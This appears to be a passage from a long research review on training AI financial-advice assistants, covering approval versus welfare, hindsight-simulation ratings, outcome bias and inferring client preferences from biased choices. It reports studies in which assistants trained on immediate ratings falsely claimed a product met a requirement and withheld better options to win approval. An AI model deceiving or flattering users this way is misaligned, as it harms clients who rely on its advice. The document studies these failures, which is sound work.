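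The shift appeared in the month people began using the assistant and was still there nine months later. Gupta also reports that investors' new purchases had lower fees and that the investors' company-specific risk fell by 11% to 14%.

### How much the change was worth

Baldinger measured the benefit with return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by diversifying poorly, which Calvet and colleagues had estimated for Swedish households. Using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, which is $430 a year in expected returns for someone with $100,000 invested.

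With the Swedish study's main benchmark, an investor would get the same improvement by reducing their portfolio's volatility by about one percentage point without giving up any expected return:

0.43 ÷ 0.452 = 0.95

Investors with less diversified portfolios gained most, with a reduction of 101 basis points. Vanguard's robo-adviser also helped the worst portfolios most, but it made the trades itself, while Mezzi's users had to decide whether to act on each recommendation.

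Return loss is an estimate of what investors can expect, and their actual returns over a few months would mostly reflect luck. As in Sweden, the estimate could also change a lot with a different benchmark. The increase in index funds is a firmer result because it does not depend on a benchmark. An efficient portfolio can still be wrong for its owner, and neither return loss nor the Sharpe ratio would show this.

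### Whether the assistant caused the change

Investors chose whether and when to use the assistant, so, as with the robo-advisers, some may already have been planning to change their portfolios. In Baldinger's data, new users had not been moving towards index funds any faster than others before they started, so an existing trend does not explain the change. But the data would not reveal a decision made just before using the assistant, such as when someone reads a book about index funds, decides to buy some and asks the assistant which ones, all in the same month.

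A change that investors did not choose gives better evidence. In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to name specific investments, and reversed the change in January 2026. The proportion of answers that explicitly recommended buying a named investment rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in place and fell by 8 points afterwards.

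This makes it hard to argue that the assistant merely attracted people who were about to buy funds. The evidence is only one change and one reversal, and they came at the turn of the year, when many investors also sell losing shares for tax reasons or pay into retirement accounts. But together with the timing of the original shift, it makes a fairly strong case that the advice changed what people bought.

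The episode also shows how a company could act on clients' approval without training a model. If Mezzi had tried several sets of instructions and kept the one that users rated highest, those ratings would have influenced what its clients bought. The process would not have tested whether those instructions led to better portfolios.

Baldinger's results apply to people who had joined a platform that analyses all their investments together, and who then chose to use its assistant. They may be unusually open to advice about diversification. The assistant could also see what they owned, which a general chatbot usually can't. Gupta reports that investors were more likely to follow answers that referred to their own holdings, while other personal information had no detectable effect. People may ask more detailed questions when they already intend to act, so that intention, rather than the answers,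 could explain part of the pattern.

### Clients whom the average may hide

Portfolios improved on average, although Baldinger had considered that a sycophantic assistant might only affirm what investors already believed and leave their portfolios unchanged. A few investors could still have received harmful encouragement despite the average improvement, like the susceptible 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Investors who named a stock they already liked seem most at risk.

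Researchers could look for such clients in data like Baldinger's. They could separate investors who sounded attached to a share they already owned and were asking about from those who sounded doubtful, then compare what the assistant told each group and what each group did next. If the platform also collected ratings, they could check whether attached investors gave higher ratings to the answers that left their portfolios concentrated. That would measure approval and welfare for the same clients and the same advice, which none of these studies does.

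### When everyone gets the same recommendation

Advice that is good for one investor could have side effects if millions follow it. In Baldinger's data, 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for one fund, Vanguard's VTI, which tracks the whole American stock market. Gupta worries about this concentration and suggests it may come from Reddit, where Vanguard's funds have many enthusiasts. VTI holds no foreign shares, so relying on it alone would also produce the kind of home bias that *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* reports.

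There is some evidence that chatbots already make investors behave more alike. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. During the outages, investors disagreed more about individual shares, and activity in different shares moved together less. This suggests that ChatGPT makes small investors' opinions more uniform, and He concludes that the resulting trades partly reflect a shared overreaction.

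Owning the same broad fund as everyone else is not much of a problem for a client, because the fund spreads their money over thousands of companies. Clients have more to lose when a chatbot leads many of them to buy the same popular share at once, since those who buy late may pay a price that earlier buyers have pushed up.

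## Collecting ratings after the consequences are known

Clients who buy a popular share late may not find out for months that they paid too much, and by then they have already rated the advice. A company could instead collect hindsight feedback, which clients give once they know what the advice led to, but for retirement savings that could mean waiting decades. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences, and its method made a shopping assistant much more useful to its customers. But luck affects investment returns far more than it affects how a television purchase turns out, so the method would need changes before it could train an advice model.

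### From conversation to hindsight rating

The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It changes how developers collect ratings and leaves the rest of RLHF much as it was. Each rating takes four steps:

1. The client asks the model for advice, and the model answers.
2. The client makes a decision, such as buying one of three televisions or none.
3. A second model, the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the client needed.
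4. The client rates the advice, knowing the outcome.

Another language model can play the client, so developers can collect thousands of ratings without anyone suffering the consequences.

The argument for the method is that an immediate rating depends on a forecast, such as how a recommended fund will do, and the model's answer has just influenced that forecast. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving the advice or by making clients too optimistic. Liang and colleagues express the difference with two averages:

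- foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the client's beliefs b(s | z)
- hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs P(s)

Here z is the client's state of mind after the conversation, s is the state of the world, and U is how well things then go for the client. In both averages the conversation affects what the client decides, as it should. It also affects how well the client expects the decision to turn out, but only in the first average. Developers can keep the world model's beliefs independent of the conversation by leaving it out of the model's prompt. The adviser then has no reason to exaggerate, even if the world model is inaccurate, because exaggeration can't change the simulated result. The protection is incomplete because the client remembers the conversation when rating it and may still reward charm.

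Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the simulation covers more time. The largest possible error shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where N is the number of further periods the client sees after the first and γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If a client gives each year 5% less weight than the last, γ is 0.95. Showing the client two years of consequences then leaves out up to 90% of what could matter, and showing 26 years still leaves out up to 26%. A year or two of simulated returns would therefore help little in judging a retirement plan.

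### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each setting the client had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose one of three options or none. The assistant could see a list of every option's features, but the client had to ask about them. The list left some features unspecified, so the assistant could please the client by making favorable claims about them without evidence.

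The researchers scored each decision by its utility to the client:

- 0 if the client bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option ÷ the price the client paid

In one example, a customer could choose between two 8K televisions, priced at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third at $1,010 whose resolution was unspecified. Buying the $1,438 set scored 1, the $1,860 set 0.77, and the $1,010 set −1. After training on immediate ratings, the assistant claimed that the cheapest set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. After training with hindsight, the assistant recommended the $1,438 set.

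The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and served as the world model. For each setting, it compared pairs of conversations with two different shops' assistants, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

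| Training method | When customers rated | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | In hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | In hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end, customers were nearly as satisfied as the scale allowed, but they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose. The other two settings showed the same pattern. A utility of 0.18 is still far below 1, so the method made the assistant only somewhat useful.

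The simulation did not need to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B itself replaced the larger model as the world model, utility still reached 0.12. But simulating 25 years of share prices is much harder than simulating whether a television has 8K resolution.

Training with hindsight also reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a test of how often answers shift with the user's stated preferences, Llama-3-8B scored 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

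### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 Americans each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Finally, everyone rated the service again.

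| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Among those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with utility. This is strong evidence that approval at the time of advice may not reflect a large difference in how well the advice serves people. It is weaker evidence about investors, because participants played a role with a requirement the researchers assigned, the assistant's replies were written in advance, and nobody spent their own money.

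The evidence that simulated customers behave like real ones is weaker. In a separate study, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But a simulation that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. An investor who is attached to a losing share would also be harder to simulate than a shopper with a fixed requirement.

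### Options the client never sees

One of the researchers' examples shows how an assistant can earn good hindsight ratings for mediocre advice. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two of the three models had, one at $950 and the other at $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81, and would have found that it met the requirement.

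Customers didn't penalize the assistant for this because they learned only about the product they had bought, a condition Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues also tested oracle hindsight, in which customers get all the information, and found that it brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

Investors would usually have only partial hindsight. If Microsoft's shares had held up, a buyer of JPMorgan's 9% note would have received every promised payment and might have rated the advice highly, without ever hearing of the 11.25% note. A client in an expensive index fund sees their balance grow, but not how much larger it would have been in the cheaper one. A client who stays in cash may get no new information at all, like the shoppers who bought nothing. Hindsight ratings can correct these mistakes only if the company shows clients what a good alternative would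 have earned.

### How long luck lasts

A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, but good investment advice can lose money and bad advice can make it. Suppose the better of two recommendations gains an average of 1 percentage point a year over the other, and the yearly difference between the two portfolios has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the yearly differences are independent and follow a normal distribution, then after n years the better advice has an expected lead of n points, with a standard deviation of 10√n. Ignoring compounding, the probability that it is ahead is:

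P = Φ(n ÷ (10√n)) = Φ(√n ÷ 10)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

| Years | Probability that the better advice is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 271 | 95% |

An advantage of 1 percentage point a year is worth a lot to a client over a working life, but after 25 years the worse advice would still be ahead almost a third of the time.

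Asking more clients would not help much, because they all live through the same market. If a million clients get one of these two recommendations in January and rate it the following January, there is a 46% chance that the worse advice will have done better for all of them. Almost all clients who judge by results would then favour it. To average out the luck, the company would need ratings from many different years.

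Training on such ratings could make the model chase returns. Suppose it recommends technology shares to some clients and a diversified fund to others, and technology shares then boom. A year later the first group gives higher ratings, and training makes the model recommend technology shares more often, after their price has risen. This could happen even if no client had asked for shares that had recently risen.

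Clients are unlikely to correct for luck. *Fooled by Randomness* (Heuer, Merkle and Weber, 2017) surveyed sophisticated retail investors and found that they judged each fund in isolation and did not allow enough for its volatility or for the number of competing funds. If 1,000 fund managers had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, which summarises research by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, reports that lucky bad managers of real funds also end up at the top alongside the good ones. Fama and French expect cheap index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds.

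Luck matters much less for some mistakes than for others. The cheaper of two funds that track the same index should be ahead after almost any year, and a dominated product always does worse, so real results are good evidence of these mistakes if the client sees the comparison. Underdiversification is the hardest mistake to detect this way. If a single share and a broad fund have the same expected return, then under the assumptions above the share is ahead half the time, however long the client waits, so ratings based on which one did better would carry no information about the unnecessary risk.

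### Judging a decision by its result

Clients may find it difficult to rate the quality of advice without being swayed by how it turned out. Psychologists call this tendency to judge decisions by their results outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students, including all the information the decision maker had. The students still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the result was good.

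*Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated one of these tests with over 2,000 people. Participants rated a physician's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The stated risk of death was 8% in the version that ended well and 2% in the version that ended badly, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating.

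*Delegated risk‑taking, accountability, and outcome bias* (Gillenkirch and Velthuis, 2023) reports an experiment closer to financial advice. Decision makers learned whether their client preferred low or high risk, then chose for that client between two gambles with the same expected payoff. Clients saw the choice and the result before giving a rating from 1 to 7. In one version the ratings were only feedback, and in another they determined the decision makers' pay.

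| Average rating | Ratings as feedback | Ratings determine pay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker followed the client's preference | 5.17 | 4.72 |
| Decision maker did not follow it | 4.02 | 4.34 |
| Result above average | 5.63 | 5.47 |
| Result below average | 3.91 | 3.69 |

Once ratings determined pay, clients almost stopped rewarding decision makers for following their preferences, but they rewarded luck as much as before. When clients could also see how other clients had done, the gap between ratings for good and bad results grew from 1.8 to 2.6 points. Decision makers then followed their clients' preferences in 57% of choices, down from 76%. An advice model trained on hindsight ratings would have a similar incentive, and many investors can easily compare their returns with other people's.

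Explaining the decision seems to reduce outcome bias. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports that, in an experiment with investment tasks, advisers could eliminate outcome bias in people's judgements by removing doubt about a decision's quality, especially after bad results. However, advised participants reacted more emotionally to bad results. A company could put a similar explanation next to the rating buttons, but the advice model should not write it. A model that learned to tell every losing client that the decision was sound but unlucky could get good ratings for bad advice.

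Simulated clients may need the same help. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested language models that write lessons for themselves after each task. The models read about an earlier run that had used one of two tools and succeeded or failed by chance. After reading about a chance failure, they sometimes went on to choose the less reliable tool. Adding a three-sentence note about decision quality to the lesson-writing instructions reduced the rate of this choice to 7.5%.

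### Simulating many futures

A simulator can run the same decision many times, until luck averages out. Forty simulated futures of 25 years each contain 1,000 years, and over 1,000 independent years the better advice in the example above is ahead with a probability of Φ(3.16), or 99.9%. The client could see a summary, for example that one plan paid for their retirement in 34 of the 40 futures and the other in 29.

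The summary matters because a single simulated future depends on luck as much as a real one does. If clients each saw one simulated year and preferred whichever advice was ahead, the better advice would win 54% of comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives it a reward advantage of only 0.16, about a quarter of the 0.62 advantage for agreement in the earlier example of the losing share. Because each client would see a different simulated year, the ratings as a whole would still favor the better advice.

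Repeating the simulation does not correct the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator assumes that last year's best funds will beat a diversified fund by 1 percentage point a year, when they will actually trail it by 1 point. The same 1,000 simulated years would then rank the wrong advice higher 99.9% of the time, and clients would have no way of noticing. Liang and colleagues argue that the adviser can't gain by misleading the client about the outcome, but the adviser can still learn the simulator's errors.

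A language model therefore seems a risky choice of simulator for investing. Models asked for stock picks already favour large American companies and recent winners, and might also simulate good returns for them. Outsiders could more easily check a conventional financial simulation, because its assumptions about fees, volatility and returns would be written down. The company could also run it under several sets of assumptions and see which advice gives better results under all of them. Advice to switch to a cheaper version of the same fund would pass this test, while advice to bet on a particular industry mostly would not.

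With a simulator like that, the company could score portfolios without asking clients anything. Clients' ratings would still add information about what they want, such as whether they would accept a 1 in 10 chance of running out of money at 85 in return for a larger income before then. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting simulations to each user's preferences and tolerance for risk, but they have not tested this. Clients may find a simulated loss easier to bear than a real one.

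### Asking clients again later

Companies can also ask clients to rate the same advice twice, without simulating anything. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this for ordinary chatbot use. It asks for a rating after a conversation about a topic such as shopping or travel. If the user later opens an email that seems related, the extension shows them the conversation and asks for another rating.

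Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations again, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of these conversations, lowering it in 32. The average change in trust was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested five measures and one could easily reach this level by chance. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework, and none of the nine topics was investing.

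The interviews are more useful than the averages. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. This participant lowered the rating because the answer was out of date, not because of bad luck. An investor might similarly discover within days that a recommended fund charges 2% a year or holds the same shares as a cheaper one. A second rating after a week could catch mistakes like these, especially if the company sent clients a comparison of fees first. But it would reveal little about whether a portfolio suits someone's retirement.

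Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the second ratings or check them against objective outcomes. They acknowledge that hindsight bias might explain some of the changes and that two weeks is too short for financial commitments. A longer study would have to deal with clients who stop responding. If those who lost money closed their accounts, the remaining ratings would make the advice look better than it was.

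### Calls for longer horizons

Other researchers argue for training on much longer-term outcomes, though they have not tested their proposals. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. They have personal guidance in mind more than investing. They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

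- scores for features of individual answers that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out for the user
- comparisons between whole conversations, based on follow-ups days or weeks later

The main technical difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which answers contributed to a result. A client might get 200 answers in a year and end it with $3,000 more than they started with, but nobody can tell from that figure alone which answers helped. Comparing whole conversations avoids judging each answer, but it needs far more follow-up data. Anderson and colleagues accept that such data would be noisy and sensitive. They reply that companies already train on engagement and similar measures, which may also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.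 They address the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see why the model disagrees with them and overrule it.

Waiting longer to collect ratings does not help if the company still measures approval. The same limit applies to OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites. Developers first optimised these systems for clicks and later for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users stayed. A bank that replaced same-day ratings with ratings collected a year later could make the same mistake.

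The choice of long-term measure matters as much as the delay. Anderson and colleagues' examples include less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Regret would be a poor target for investment advice, since clients would regret following sound advice if the market then had a bad year, and the model would learn to stop giving it. Whether a client has built up an emergency fund or understands their fund's fees depends much less on the market.

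## Inferring a client's interests from biased choices

Collecting ratings later changes when clients judge the advice, but training still treats their judgement as correct. Some researchers instead treat behaviour as the product of a person's aims and errors, and try to infer the aims. A developer who could do this for investing could learn from biased clients without copying their biases. But the developer must first assume which parts of the behaviour are errors, and clients' choices alone can't confirm those assumptions.

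### Working backwards from choices

Many methods for learning what people want from what they do assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would then appear to want to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for two specific errors instead. One was false beliefs. The other was hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that makes people abandon their own plans:

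value now = reward ÷ (1 + kd)

Here d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they take the $100 after all. This may be why the employees in the survey that Beshears and colleagues discuss planned to save more but almost never did.

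The method considers many possible people, who differ in their aims, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It then uses Bayes' rule to favour those who would probably have acted as the real person did:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

In one test, a character ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. On the way to the cafe, the character took a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that left out impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the cafe, because the detour made sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the character preferred the cafe.

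Both figures are close to 50%, so the test mostly shows that the evidence was similarly ambiguous for the model and the people. Evans and colleagues also want a better standard than other people's guesses. A better standard matters for investing because someone who keeps their own losing shares may not recognise the same habit in others as a mistake.

### Time spent as evidence

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a similar problem on online platforms. They compare some users to a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping that the host will take the bowl away. In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and each item costs W in time. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, while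 system 1 makes the user continue regardless with probability p. For people who use the platform at all:

average benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

average items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The table shows what happens when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
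| More compulsive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

Users view three items in both the second and third rows, but benefit twice as much in the second. A company that sees only how long people stay can't tell these cases apart, even if it wants to help its users. If it keeps making the content more compulsive because usage is rising, users end up with no benefit, and making it any more compulsive after that causes them to quit.

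Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the company gather other evidence by asking users how long they had wanted to stay, checking whether fewer people were visiting, or inserting breaks. If many users leave at a break, they were probably staying on impulse. A broker could try a similar pause with clients who keep asking its chatbot for trading ideas.

The model assumes that system 2's wishes are the user's real ones. It also describes people in conflict with themselves, and a client who doesn't know their fund is overpriced has no such conflict. That client would report no regret and would happily return after a break, so the approach seems better suited to detecting excessive trading than neglect of fees.

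### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from errors

These models can infer aims only because their designers decided in advance what errors look like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that designers must make some such assumption. They divide a person into a set of aims and a "planner", which turns aims into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of aims, some planner would produce that behaviour from those aims.

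Consider an investor who bought JPMorgan's 9% note when an otherwise identical note paid 11.25%. At least four explanations fit the purchase:

- The investor wanted more money but chose badly.
- The investor wanted less money and chose well.
- The investor wanted to do exactly what they did, whatever it was.
- The investor wanted nothing in particular and acted mechanically.

Watching the investor longer would not help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the investor would do in every situation.

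Choosing the simplest explanation of a client's behaviour doesn't reliably identify what the client wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the aims and the planner. By this measure, "wanted to do exactly what they did" is among the simplest explanations, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the aims and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell someone who pursues wealth badly from someone who pursues poverty well.

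They also argue that any realistic explanation is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. This is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed aims doesn't depend on it.

In practice, nobody thinks that buyers of the 9% note wanted less money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. For dominated products, we need only one such assumption, that investors prefer more money to less.

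*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that, under suitable assumptions, an observer can sometimes recover exact preferences from people who decide imperfectly, and that uncertainty makes this easier. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method infers only how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another. For example, an investor might weigh the risk of selling a share that recovers against the risk of keeping one that falls further.

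### Why a client keeps a losing share

Inferring a client's interests from the disposition effect requires more debatable assumptions. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for shares that are now worth $6,000 and refuses to sell. The client may wrongly believe that fallen shares tend to recover, or may have no such belief but hate selling at a loss.

Barberis and Xiong (2008), in *Realization Utility*, model the second possibility. Their investor feels pleasure or pain at the moment of sale, in proportion to the gain or loss. The investor is also impatient, so they take gains early and put off losses, selling at a loss only when a sudden need for cash forces them to.

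The two clients behave alike but need different advice. An adviser should tell the first that a fall in price is no reason to expect a recovery. The second isn't mistaken about the shares, but may not know that keeping them has a tax cost. If gains are taxed at 15%, selling could save the client up to $600 in tax this year on other gains. The adviser can ask whether avoiding an unpleasant sale is worth that much, and a client who says yes isn't obviously making a mistake.

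An experiment by Weber and Camerer (1998), which Barberis and Xiong describe, tried to separate the two explanations. Participants traded six shares whose chances of rising in each period ranged from 35% to 65%, without knowing which share had which chance. Like real investors, they tended to keep shares that had lost value. In another version, the experimenter sold everyone's shares and let participants buy back whatever they liked. People who expected their losing shares to recover should have bought them back, but the participants did not.

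Barberis and Xiong take this as support for the view that selling losing shares was painful. But inertia could produce the same result, since people who had kept a share only because they never got round to selling it wouldn't buy it back. Ben-David and Hirshleifer also found no clear sign in trading records that a dislike of selling at a loss causes the disposition effect, so the experiment may not describe most investors.

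A client who sells at a large loss may still dislike selling at a loss. *Dynamic Trading with Realization Utility* (Dai, Qin and Wang, 2023) models investors who feel pain when they sell at a loss, and predicts that some with very large losses will sell immediately.

An advice model could run a milder version of the experiment with the question, "If you had $6,000 in cash today, would you buy these shares?" It could also correct the mistaken belief and then check again whether the client wants to sell. Suppose a client is equally likely to hold the mistaken belief or to hate selling at a loss. Suppose also that, after the correction, 70% of clients with the mistaken belief would sell, but only 10% of those who hate selling at a loss would. A client who sells then has an 88% chance of having held the mistaken belief. One who refuses has a 75% chance of hating to sell at a loss and a 25% chance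 of still holding the mistaken belief.

A company could try the same thing with ratings. In the earlier example, clients with losing shares preferred agreement 65% of the time, which gave agreeing answers a reward advantage of 0.62. Suppose a random half of these clients first read a short explanation of why the purchase price is irrelevant, and then preferred agreement only 55% of the time. The advantage would fall to 0.20, so the mistaken belief would account for at least 0.42 of the 0.62. It could account for more, since Beshears and colleagues report that brief education often has little effect.

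Even if the company knew that a client hated selling at a loss, it would have to decide whether to respect that feeling. Barberis and Xiong suspect that the feeling comes from a rule of thumb that successful investors sell at a gain and unsuccessful ones at a loss. If so, the feeling rests partly on a mistake.

### Which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid questions about hidden aims by defining welfare in terms of choices. They separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as its timing, the default option or the presentation of the information. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the person's choice changes with the conditions, the analyst can't rank the options without grounds to disregard some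 of the choices.

Applied strictly, this rule often yields no conclusion. Suppose a client chooses the more expensive of two S&P 500 funds after reading their prospectuses, but the cheaper one after seeing a table of fees. To conclude that the cheaper fund is better, the analyst has to disregard the first choice as confused, which most people would accept.

Two analysts might disagree about a client who keeps a losing share when the account page shows the purchase price, but sells it when the page shows only the current value. One might disregard the decision to keep the share because the purchase price is irrelevant to future returns, while the other might count it because the client's regret is real. The main objection to the approach is that this judgment depends on the analyst's own values.

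Bernheim and Rangel offer one way to tell whether a feature belongs to an option or to the conditions of choice, which is to ask whether it would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The discomfort of deciding to sell at a loss might disappear if someone else decided, which would make it a condition of the choice. Barberis and Xiong suggest that Weber and Camerer's participants were relieved when the experimenter sold their losing shares for them. Some clients might feel the same relief when a robo-adviser sells automatically.

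With this test, the analyst must still decide which choices to disregard. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would dismiss the later choice as a lapse of self-control, and others would dismiss the earlier one as too detached from the experience. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle this and that analysts may disregard different choices, but they reply that their framework at least shows what the analysts disagree about. A company that used the framework for an advice model could publish the kinds of choices it disregards, and clients or regulators could object.

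### How often to ask about risk

Robo-advisers face a practical version of this problem. A client's tolerance for risk may really change, for example after a rise in income, but answers to questions about risk also swing with the market. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, calculate how often the software should ask. In their model:

reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × average surprise)

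The average surprise is how far monthly market returns have exceeded expectations, on average, since the client was last asked, and β is the client's sensitivity to it. If β is 4 and the market returns 5.8 percentage points more than expected in a month, a client who answers every month will understate their risk aversion by 21%. With longer gaps between questions, good and bad months tend to cancel out, but real changes in risk aversion take longer to detect.

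The table applies the researchers' approximate formula to a client with a β of 4, assuming annual market volatility of 20% and a 5% chance each month that the client's true risk aversion changes, often by a lot.

| Months between questions | Average error in estimated risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

Asking this client every four months works best, and asking once a year is about as bad as asking every month. For a client a quarter as sensitive to the market, the best interval is two months. Capponi and colleagues note that the robo-adviser Wealthfront let clients change their risk score only once a month, and encouraged those who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager.

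Clients can talk to a chatbot at any time, and many will probably turn to it after a sharp market rise or fall, when their answers are least reliable. An advice model could record what a worried client says about risk, but ask again a few months later before recommending a permanent change.

The calculation depends on the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Capponi and colleagues treat a client's reaction to recent returns as a bias, but treat greater caution in recessions as a real change in the client's preferences. Share prices often fall around the start of a recession, so the two could be hard to tell apart in a client's behaviour.

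They also ask whether the software should follow that extra caution. They simulate ten years of investing for clients who held 60% of their money in shares in normal times.

| Shares held in recessions | Average total gain | Loss exceeded in 1% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 74% | 11.7% |
| 60% | 88% | 11.8% |
| 78% | 104% | 13.4% |

Clients who reduced their shareholdings in recessions gave up a good deal of return for very little protection against the worst results. This finding depends heavily on the assumption, based on historical data, that shares return an average of 13.7% a year in recessions and 8.1% otherwise. Capponi and colleagues recommend keeping the proportion of shares constant, partly because recessions are hard to identify as they happen. That seems sensible for most clients, but someone who could lose their job in a recession may need the money before prices recover.

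### When to defer to the client

A company that is allowed to treat clients' choices as errors has a lot of power over them. A broker that earns money from trading could decide that clients who rarely trade are suffering from inertia, and nothing the clients did could prove it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann go further, arguing that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

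There are other good reasons to defer to clients' choices. Clients know things about their families, jobs and fears that an adviser may never learn. Some also value making their own decisions, like the clients who left the American robo-adviser because they wanted to manage their own money. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a paper by Bernheim, argues that respecting choices avoids assumptions about people's underlying aims that may be impossible to verify. And if a widely used model relies on a wrong theory of its clients' errors, it will give all of them the same bad advice.

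But an adviser can't simply defer to a client's choice when that choice depends on how the adviser presents the options. For example, automatic enrolment at least doubled participation in retirement plans, so neither enrolling people by default nor leaving them out was neutral. Leaving a factual mistake uncorrected also fails to respect the client's aims. Someone who keeps a share only because they expect it to recover is trying to make money, and would want to know if that expectation was unfounded.

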